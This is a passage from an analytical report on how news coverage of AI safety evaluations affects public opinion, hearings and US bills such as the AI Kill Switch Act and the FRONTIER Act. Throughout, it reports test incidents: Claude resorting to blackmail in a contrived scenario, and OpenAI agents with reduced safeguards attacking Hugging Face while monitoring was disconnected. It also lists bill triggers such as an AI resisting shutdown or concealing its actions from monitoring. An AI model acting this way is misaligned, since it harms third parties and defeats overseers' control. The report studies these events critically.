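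Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones even after reading about catastrophe. But the evidence against distraction is slightly more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, catastrophic headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

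The experiments are a limited guide to news about evaluations. The headlines described risks, and none of the groups compared two accounts of the same test. The main question also mixes worry with belief, because someone can think AI could cause a disaster without worrying about it. And since the control group read nothing, part of the effect could come from reading anything about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, addressed this problem by giving its baseline group a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

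Coverage could also affect institutions without changing many individual minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result as evidence that individual readers aren't distracted, but notes that it doesn't show how warnings affect funding and regulatory attention. An online experiment on members of the public can't detect whether news changes which issues people in power treat as important, a form of agenda setting.

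Messages about nearby harms, such as unemployment, damaged relationships and poor mental health, may move the public more than messages about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached that conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, partly from a message test with 1,063 people. The researchers work in advocacy and wanted to know what would mobilise people rather than what would inform them.

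One study, by the consultancy Engagious (2026), did use a real test incident. It tried out messages about AI on focus groups in two rounds. The first version criticised the people who run AI companies and persuaded liberals more than conservatives. Between the rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face attack became public, so the consultants replaced the criticism with a simple account of the attack. They report a "sizable persuasive effect" and say many participants were horrified.

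This is weak evidence about persuasion, because the consultants wrote the account to alarm people, the groups were small, and participants weren't randomly assigned to the two versions. The more useful finding is that most participants hadn't heard of the attack before the session, although it had been in the headlines for weeks. Focus groups can't show how common that was nationally, but people who follow AI news could easily overestimate how many others have heard of a story like this.

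*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides weaker evidence still. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin moderated. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50% to 70%.

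That 20-point jump exaggerates the change. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimate was ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker in the room. An hour with an author is also very different from a two-minute news story.

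### Polls before and after July 2026

The July incidents offered a rare chance to see whether news about evaluations shifts public opinion. Ideally, a pollster would have asked the same question in June and again in August. The available polls come close to this but fall short.

Public opinion of AI seems to have been fairly steady just before the incidents. In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania finished a survey on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In that survey, 39.5% expected AI's effect on the US over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 41.9% in February and March, a change well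 within the margin of error.

Annenberg's survey could detect a real shift in opinion. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. Most of the respondents were the same people both times, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise.

Polls after July found that many Americans were worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A week later, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of respondents to a poll by the AP-NORC research centre said AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to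 slow AI development but not stop it.

These questions differ from the ones Pew and Annenberg asked, so the difference between any two figures would mean very little. Reuters reported a trend under the headline *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), but a record in September could come from the summer's news or from a years-long rise. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024.

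Other worries were growing too. In polling by Gallup (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. By the end of September, Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and Amodei had called for slower development. Even with two perfectly matched polls, it would be hard to separate the effect of the test incidents from the effects of these other developments.

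The polls show that support for regulation came first. In the Annenberg survey, 65% already thought in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports broad support for regulation in a 2023 national survey, with people who saw more risk in AI more likely to favour it. That survey can't establish whether alarming news raises worry and worry raises support for laws, because it measured everything at one time. People who distrust companies in general could easily see risk in AI and favour regulation without any influence from the news.

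### What people believe AI can do

In *The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic researchers Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic staff think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff also think that by that date AI could handle 80% or more of what they now do in their jobs, compared with 5% of US workers.

The public and insiders mostly agreed about what AI could do at the time, according to a Korean summary of the survey report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) ("Study of differences in expectations of AI progress by 2030"). The survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August, shortly after the first test incidents. If exaggerated headlines had badly distorted beliefs about current ability, the public would probably have rated AI well above where insiders did. It didn't, though overestimates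 and underestimates could cancel out in an average, and neither group's opinion measures what AI can do.

The disagreement about the future seems to have more to do with experience than with news. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. The staff work with the technology all day, but they also chose to join an AI company and have a financial interest in its success. The survey can't show which of these matters most, or whether the staff are right.

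Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap between the public and a different set of experts. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. If the experts are closer, the public's main mistake will have been to underestimate AI, whereas people usually worry that hype leads the public to overestimate it.

Neither survey tested whether coverage changed anyone's beliefs. The closest thing to such a test is the rating Hoes and Gilardi used, which was partly about what AI is capable of. But it covered disasters, and nobody has shown that a story about, say, METR's time-horizon chart changes what people think AI can do at work.

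### Why news use and attitudes tell us so little

Comparing how much AI news people say they see with what they think of AI doesn't show how coverage affects their views. The Annenberg survey illustrates the problem, because it measured how much people had heard, read or seen about AI, which is broader than news.

| Group, June–July 2026 | Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | Expected a negative effect on the US |
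| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy AI users | 91% | 29% |
| People who hadn't used AI in the past month | 53% | 54% |
| Aged 18–29 | 89% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 69% | 30% |

Neither the first two rows nor the last two show an effect of hearing about AI, because the groups differ in many other ways. Heavy users hear about AI partly because they use it, and they may use it because they already liked it. Young people also face a longer working life with it. Comparing the first two rows suggests that hearing about AI reassures people, while comparing the last two suggests that it alarms them, even though both comparisons use the same survey answers.

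Statisticians can adjust for differences such as age and AI use, but only if those differences were measured. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who are worried about AI may seek out worrying stories. A late 2025 Anthropic survey had the same problem. In it, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Using AI might reduce people's worry, or less worried people might be more willing to try it. Random assignment avoids the problem because the groups then differ, apart from chance, only in what they read.

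### How readers interpret careful wording

The best experiments on how people understand research claims in the news come from health and psychology. In *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017) ran four experiments asking people to rate or rank headlines by how strongly one thing caused another. Participants put direct statements such as "makes" and "increases" highest, "can make" and "can increase" second, and "might cause", "linked" and "associated with" lowest. They didn't consistently tell the phrases in the lowest group apart.

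Fradera (2017) writes that about a fifth of the articles in the 2014 study of UK universities contained an exaggeration, if only the differences that readers notice are counted. Bratton and colleagues mention that a German team dropped part of the same distinction from its coding scale after a pilot test.

Readers can also infer a cause from wording that claims only an association. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) used invented medical-sounding words so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants read, for example, that Themaglin was associated with a higher risk of Pneuben, and then chose which caused the other. About 87% chose the first as the cause of the second. Each version of the experiment had roughly 100 participants.

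People answering that question had to pick a cause. In a further experiment, Gershman and Ullman added the option that a third factor caused both, and most people still read the statements about risk as causal. With the phrase "is associated with" alone, most took the non-causal option, but 47% still chose a cause. Readers may therefore infer a cause even when a reporter copies a paper's cautious wording. Saying outright that the study can't show cause would probably work better.

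It isn't clear how far these results apply to AI tests, where verbs such as "can" have a different meaning. "Can" weakens a claim about cause in "coffee can increase anxiety", but it makes a claim about ability in "AI can hack most offices". A reader might take the second sentence to mean that the system once managed it, that it usually manages it or that it is doing it now. The qualifiers that matter most in AI stories are phrases such as "in a simulated network" and "with its safeguards off", which neither Adams and colleagues nor Gershman and Ullman tested.

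Some readers ask a chatbot what happened and never see the reporter's wording. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right while failing on context and judgement. Those audits concerned conspiracy theories and other harmful narratives, but the same weakness would seriously distort accounts of test results. A chatbot could correctly report that Claude resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs but leave out that the testers had given it only two options, and an audit that counted only factual errors would miss the omission.

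The OECD's AI-written entry on the Hugging Face attack, which left out the test, is a real example of this kind of omission.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave people accurate and distorted reports of the same AI test and then checked what they understood. This is the central gap in the evidence, because without such an experiment nobody can say how much harm the omissions in the July headlines or the blackmail stories did.

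It wouldn't be hard to run. Using the invented office-network test, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four short items:

- an accurate sentence, with the password, the disabled alarms and the free tool that did about as well
- the headline "AI can hack most offices"
- the headline "AI no better than an old script, tests show"
- a chatbot's summary of the full report

Everyone would then answer the same questions about what the testers did, how many of 100 ordinary offices the model could break into, and how worried they themselves were. The questions would need a "don't know" option because people who read only a headline can't know about the password. A reader who knows that something is missing is better informed than one who confidently assumes that the model broke in unaided. The answers would not show whether a newspaper would lose readers by printing the longer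 version.

An experiment would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of correct answers, at the usual 5% significance threshold. With four groups, that comes to about 1,540 people, roughly half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for the smallest of their three experiments.

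## From news reports to hearings and bills

Researchers can often use legislators' dated drafts, letters and hearing records to check whether an idea came before or after the news story that supposedly inspired it. They can't run an experiment that randomly assigns members of Congress to read good or bad headlines.

Political scientists have long studied whether news sets the agenda for politicians as well as for the public. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) reviewed studies with conflicting answers and argued that the effect depends on the type of issue, the type of coverage and the political moment, since politicians behave differently during election campaigns. The results also depend on what researchers count as the agenda. News affects speeches and parliamentary questions more easily than laws and budgets, which take longer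 and need other people's agreement. On this account, news of an alarming AI test should quickly produce questions and letters but do much less to change what bills contain.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. News coverage of AI had grown enormously by then, but officials could also try ChatGPT for themselves, so the survey can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of using the product. About half (52%) felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, compared with 30% who felt adequately informed, so many officials have to rely on other people's accounts of what AI can do.

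### The blackmail test at a House hearing

In June 2025, the House committee on competition with China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians". Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* is the most detailed account of those used here. It is based on the video and quotes a summary by the policy analyst Peter Wildeford. According to Wildeford, Rep. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an Anthropic paper in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer" in a test scenario.

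Anthropic's system card supports the phrase "attempted to blackmail", but "chief engineer" is less accurate. The engineer was fictional, and someone listening to the hearing could easily have thought Dunn meant a senior person at Anthropic. Neither account of the exchange includes the most important condition, which is that the testers had left the model only two options.

Dunn asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told him he shouldn't, because the company publishes this kind of research, and added that people should study Chinese models as closely. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better". Mowshowitz points out that publishing a finding doesn't explain why nobody should worry about it. Clark would have answered the question better by describing the set-up, since behaviour in such a contrived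 scenario is weak evidence about a bank's chatbot.

Dunn may not have learned about the test from the news. He referred to a paper, and Clark, Anthropic's witness, had already raised the blackmail findings in his opening statement. The company's staff had wanted something to describe to policymakers, and in this case Clark described it to them himself.

Most of the hearing was about China. Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, warned of a "rogue AI army," showed a film clip he said was from *The Matrix* (Mowshowitz says it wasn't), and promoted his own bill. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that could soon carry out their own research and development. Thirteen months later, Moran co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Many reporters presented the act as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but his questions at the hearing show that he was interested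 in the subject before then.

### Congress and Mythos Preview

Nine days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news story on the official website of Min, a California Democrat who took part, reports that many members worried openly about the model. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race meant "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill people but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

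The same story refers to the model's "apparent ability" to hack banks, government agencies and major corporations. It attributes the claim of exceptional power to Anthropic, but no published test had measured attacks on a working bank. None of the questions in the story were about how the model had been tested. Members also discussed deepfake pornography, chatbots handling federal data and the military's use of AI, so Mythos seems to have made an existing discussion more urgent without changing its subject much.

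Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* credits the model with getting Congress to take notice, and the senators it interviewed were paying attention. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, doubted that every AI company would have been as careful about releasing such a model. But Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had not yet decided whether he wanted one sweeping bill or several narrow ones.

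The article also describes a bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI. They introduced it in the U.S. Senate in 2025, so it was not a response to Mythos, though a quick reading of the article could suggest that it was. The bill provides for standardised and classified testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations.

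### Bills that were older than the news

OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, and two House bills followed on 23 July. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story republished by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor, reports that the sponsors acted "in light of" the admission. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) makes the same link and attributes the attack to "ChatGPT", the consumer product, although the agents were running on other software with reduced safeguards.

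The posted text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)," three days before Hugging Face reported an intrusion and eight days before OpenAI took responsibility. Unless somebody had told the sponsors privately, the attack can't have inspired the bill. They drafted it before the disclosures and introduced it afterwards. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) explains the chronology correctly in its text, but its headline wrongly puts the bill's introduction before the breach.

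The other main federal proposals on frontier AI also had earlier origins:

| Proposal | Before OpenAI's disclosure | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Draft dated 13 July | Introduced on 23 July, with the attack as an example |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Broader discussion draft in June | Text dated 22 July, introduced the next day |
| Federal incident-reporting framework (Moran) | Introduced in June | Moran co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act |
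| National Security Agency testing before release (Warner) | Already proposed | Warner cited the attack in support |
| Federal evaluation programme (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Introduced in 2025 | Hawley wrote to OpenAI in September |

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a July bill, as drawn from a June draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered that draft seven weeks before the disclosure. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in SB 53, a law that California passed in 2025.

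News did affect how the sponsors talked. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, describing an AI model "that has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". OpenAI had deliberately reduced the guardrails before the test. Lieu's bill doesn't use the word "rogue" and relies on definitions his office had settled before the news coverage.

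### What the Kill Switch Act would require

The bill applies to companies that sell access to very large AI systems, defined as those developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. It would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off users and shut it down. It would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security.

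A covered incident is any of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

If the department decides that one has happened, it can order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. Fines can reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

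However, the definition covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began inside a test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* therefore concluded that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the new emergency power. Most of the agents were also running on a model that OpenAI hadn't released, and the bill covers companies that make a system available to others.

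A lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and nobody was controlling the environment once the agents were inside another company's systems. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which has no such definition, so the argument might well fail. The sponsors had a sensible reason to exempt tests, since otherwise every experiment that provoked a model into hiding something would become a reportable incident. If the exemption ended when a test affected outsiders, the bill would avoid that problem and still cover what happened in July.

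General coverage mostly missed this. Politico saw the text before other outlets, but its *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) listed the triggers without mentioning the exemption. Reuters also left out the exemption when it explained the loss-of-control provision. A reader of either would reasonably assume the bill would have let the government step in after an attack like OpenAI's.

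Tom's Hardware also corrected the bill's sponsors. It reports that their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), said the Commerce Department had used export law to shut down two Anthropic models in June. In fact, the department had barred foreign nationals from using the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

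### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would regulate testing more directly. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a report when it releases the model, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and how much it used outside testers. Large developers would also need an annual audit by a third party with no financial interest in them. The very largest would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report to the government at least every six months.

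These provisions would legally require much of what companies now choose to put in a system card. Developers also couldn't knowingly make inaccurate statements in the report or "convey a false impression" about its required subjects, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That rule wouldn't cover the launch announcement, which a hurried journalist is more likely to read than the report.

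The bill would also require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Such incidents include loss of control of a model, and the only exemption for tests covers deceptive behaviour in evaluations designed to provoke it. The text doesn't define "loss of control", but if OpenAI's models were above the computing threshold, the company would probably have had to report the July attack. Lieu mentioned the attack more prominently than the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor did, although the FRONTIER Act is more relevant to it. In the statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, talks about innovation and clear rules and doesn't mention OpenAI.

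According to CFO Dive, the bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or use after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk".

Neither bill has become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported at the end of November that the Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. After four months of news, its thresholds, reporting deadline, fines and exemption for tests were the same as in the July draft.

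The dispute over the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has mostly concerned state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in several areas. On 19 November its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, but revised bill text hadn't followed. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants to pass his bill before the current Congress ends in January, when unpassed bills lapse.

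### Letters that cite the news

The clearest case of a news story entering an official document came on 10 August. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that 29 House members wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic. The OpenAI letter cited the Reuters report about disconnected monitoring systems. OpenAI hadn't announced the disconnection, and the lawmakers used the report to ask how the company watches its agents during tests.

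That shows the value of journalism better than any headline about the attack, because the members couldn't have got the information from a company announcement. Reuters hadn't been able to establish whether the monitoring problem was connected to the Hugging Face attack, and people who use its reporting need to keep that qualification. The letter mentions the two subjects together, which is reasonable in a question but would be misleading as a statement of fact.

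Like much other coverage, Rozen's story reports that both companies' agents "had broken out of their environments", although Anthropic's agents had been online from the start. CFO Dive also described an escape, though it quoted Anthropic's explanation that a clearer prompt might have prevented the problem. A legislator who missed this difference could choose the wrong remedy. Stronger containment addresses what happened at OpenAI, while Anthropic mainly needed to configure its tests properly and tell the models which systems were off limits.

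On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, Trahan called for hearings and wrote that "We can't run AI safety on the honor system." In September, Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). His letter referred to "AI models going rogue". Agenda-setting research would predict quick responses like these, which take far less political effort than passing a law. They can still have an effect, because companies have to decide what to put in writing.

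### Other ways that test results reach legislators

The government's firmest action of 2026 on a test result seems to have started with a technical report rather than news coverage. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the June export controls came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls, which lasted from 12 June to 30 June, took two models away from every customer, while months of news coverage of Mythos had produced proposals.

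Companies also talk to officials directly. Raw Story reports that Anthropic alerted the federal government to what Mythos could do. Warner spoke with OpenAI employees after the July disclosure, and Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, received a briefing. On 9 September, LaCasse reports, OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". A company that lobbies for a law and also supplies much of the evidence about the danger has considerable influence over the law's terms, even when its evidence is sound.

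Evaluators also speak to lawmakers directly. Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, planned a closed briefing in September with speakers including Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and had read the agents' messages. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had heard about worries over access from evaluators themselves, wrote AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2026 along with SB 813, under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess new models. Both bills date from early 2025, and neither includes the kill switch requirement in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

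Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so its findings can reach ministers directly. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents to the European Commission. With arrangements like these, officials rely less on news coverage for information, although it still affects how much public pressure they feel.

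Advocacy groups also stay involved in an issue for much longer than any news story lasts. Mark Beall testified at the June 2025 hearing and appeared at the April 2026 roundtable for the AI Policy Network, a group that favours some safeguards on powerful AI. The network endorsed the Kill Switch Act on the day its sponsors introduced it. The public record doesn't show how much the network's staff influenced the bill's text, but they had at least a year to make their case to members such as Moran.

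*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the main study of what legislators hear in public hearings. It covers about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach counts ten industry representatives but gives two totals for the witnesses, 16 and 21, so industry's share was either 63% or 48%. Both figures are higher than industry's share of sources in British AI news in 2018, which researchers put at a third.

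Leach argues that senators often repeated industry claims without the original qualifications. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company's tools might "one day" help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't yet. At the second, Blumenthal said there "are enormously productive uses" of AI, "whether it is curing cancer" or treating other diseases. Dick Durbin, then chair of the Judiciary Committee, mentioned software that turns a website sketched on a napkin into working code, which sounds much like OpenAI's GPT-4 launch demonstration two months earlier.

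In these examples, the caveats disappeared between a witness and a senator, with no journalist involved. However, Leach is a critic of the industry who chose quotations to illustrate themes and didn't count how often senators dropped a qualification. Blumenthal may have picked up the cancer claim somewhere else. Coding every claim in the transcripts against its source, as the health researchers did with press releases, would give much firmer evidence.

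Sometimes a warning influences lawmakers more than any test. LaCasse cites a Semafor report that Cruz, Sen. Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, were negotiating an AI safety bill "motivated largely by" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Cruz had still been undecided in the spring, after Mythos. Coxon's warning contained no new evaluation result, but the story of one person giving up a job was easy to understand, and it came soon after the summer's incidents.

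### Overreaction or overdue action

Some critics think Congress panicked. In the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) warns that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". President Trump complained in August that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

The bill requires a finding that a covered incident has occurred, consultation with two other senior officials and a proportionate response, so "on a whim" is too strong. But the complaint has some basis, because a company would have to obey an order before any court had reviewed it. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request would go to the same department and would count as refused if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court, where a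 ruling might take months.

Supporters reply that Congress is late. In Roll Call's story, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. Warner called the OpenAI incident "precisely why we need secure testing" with government agencies involved. At the April roundtable, Rep. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible rules in place before it was too late.

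The record so far doesn't fit either view very well. The main provisions were already written before July's headlines, which is evidence against an overreaction. Nothing has passed, so the coverage doesn't seem to have prompted overdue action either. The headlines do seem to have drawn attention to bills that would otherwise have had little. That attention helps sponsors find allies, and it may matter a good deal if House Democrats, who take control in January, set up the select committee on AI that some of them want. The June export order, which responded to a private test report and lasted 18 days, is a better candidate for an overreaction.

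### Evidence that would isolate the coverage

It is hard to show that the quality of news coverage, rather than the event itself, changed a bill, because the event and its coverage usually come at the same time. A lawmaker who tightens a bill after a real attack may be responding sensibly to the attack, however the press covered it.

Reporting errors can help show whether news coverage influenced a bill. If a reporting error appears in a bill and isn't in any company or evaluator document, the drafters probably got it from the news. For instance, a provision aimed only at AI systems that abandon their assigned goals would suggest that the drafters had believed the "rogue" headlines, since OpenAI's agents had kept their assigned goals. Details that only journalists reported can also be evidence. If a bill required companies to keep monitoring connected during tests, and its sponsors had signed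 the August letter, that would be reasonably good evidence that the Reuters story had influenced the bill.

Researchers could also compare the FRONTIER Act, whose text is dated one day after OpenAI's disclosure, line by line with the June version. Some changes could be responses to the attack, but others will have come from ordinary negotiation, and researchers would need staff emails or interviews to tell them apart. They could also compare legislators who read different accounts of the same event. This may be possible in German-speaking countries, where many regional papers ran the same agency story, which omitted the reduced safeguards, while a few outlets did their own reporting. Researchers could then match state legislators' questions with what their local papers had printed.

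The Kill Switch Act's exemption for tests may be a simpler case. Tom's Hardware pointed out the gap in July, and Broadband Breakfast described it in November. If Lieu's next version covers attacks on outsiders that begin inside a test, his staff could say whether they made the change after reading those stories or after hearing from OpenAI, METR or a rival's lobbyist.

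## What makes coverage of evaluations more accurate

Hardly anyone has tested the proposals for improving news coverage of AI evaluations. The best evidence on what works comes from health news, where researchers edited press releases before they went out and then examined the resulting coverage.

### The trial of edited press releases

For *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), nine UK press offices at journals, universities and funders sent the researchers their health releases just before publication. The researchers randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups:

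- 64 got wording edits, which kept strong claims such as "increases" for experiments and used "may" or "is linked to" for studies that had only observed a correlation
- 79 got an added statement about whether the study could show cause and effect
- 80 got both
- 89 got a pointless change of synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage"

The press offices could accept, alter or reject the edits. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release had been in. In each pair below, the first figure is for releases with the edit.

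| Outcome | By assigned group | By what the release said when published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% v 52% | 60% v 32% |
| Story's main claim matched the evidence | 62% v 60% | 67% v 39% |
| Story said whether the study could show cause | 15% v 10% | 20% v under 1% |
| Release got coverage (wording edits) | 55% v 55% | No clear difference (58% and 60%) |
| Release got coverage (added statement) | 53% v 56% | 66% v 52% |

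Comparing the assigned groups is fairer, because releases were randomly chosen to get the edits. Only the difference for headlines was statistically significant. But the test was weak, because press offices accepted only 41% of the headline suggestions and about 60% of the others, and many draft releases were already careful. By publication, the main claim matched the evidence in 91% of releases in the groups with wording edits and in 82% of the rest.

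The right-hand column compares what journalists actually received, so it loses the benefit of randomisation. Studies that lead to careful releases may also be easier to report carefully.

A rough calculation suggests that the two columns are consistent. Stories were 28 percentage points more likely to have a matching main claim when the release had one. If the release caused that whole difference, a nine-point gap between the groups of releases should have produced a gap of about 2.5 points in the news, and the gap in the trial was two points. The same calculation for the added statements predicts about 4.5 points, and the gap in the trial was five. The randomised result is therefore what one would expect if the larger effect were real, but it is too small to prove that.

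The evidence is strongest for adding a statement to the press release about whether the study could show cause. Journalists almost never included one unless the release did, and the type of study is unlikely to explain this. Even when the release had such a statement, four stories in five left it out. Neither kind of edit detectably reduced coverage.

Publicity about the problem may also help. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared press releases from the six months after the 2014 study of UK universities appeared with those from the same months a year earlier. The share that overstated a cause fell from 28% to 13%, but it had been 19% in 2011, so the 2014 figure may have been unusually high. The share of news stories that did so fell from 30% to 20%, which could be chance.

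Repeating the trial for AI would mean letting outsiders edit randomly chosen launch announcements, and companies with a product to sell would probably refuse. A government institute or an evaluator such as METR could run the trial on its own announcements.

### Outside experts and caveats

Journalists' usual safeguard is to call someone who had no part in the study. Among the UK and Dutch health stories that Bossema and colleagues coded, 13% of those with a new quote from an outside expert exaggerated the causal claim, compared with 28% of those without one. But only 46 stories had such a quote, and six of them exaggerated. At the 28% rate, about 13 would have, so the difference amounts to about seven stories.

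Reporters who have time to call an outsider may also have time to read the paper. But time can't easily explain everything, because getting any new quote takes time, and new quotes in general made no difference (28% v 26%). Most of those quotes came from the study's own authors.

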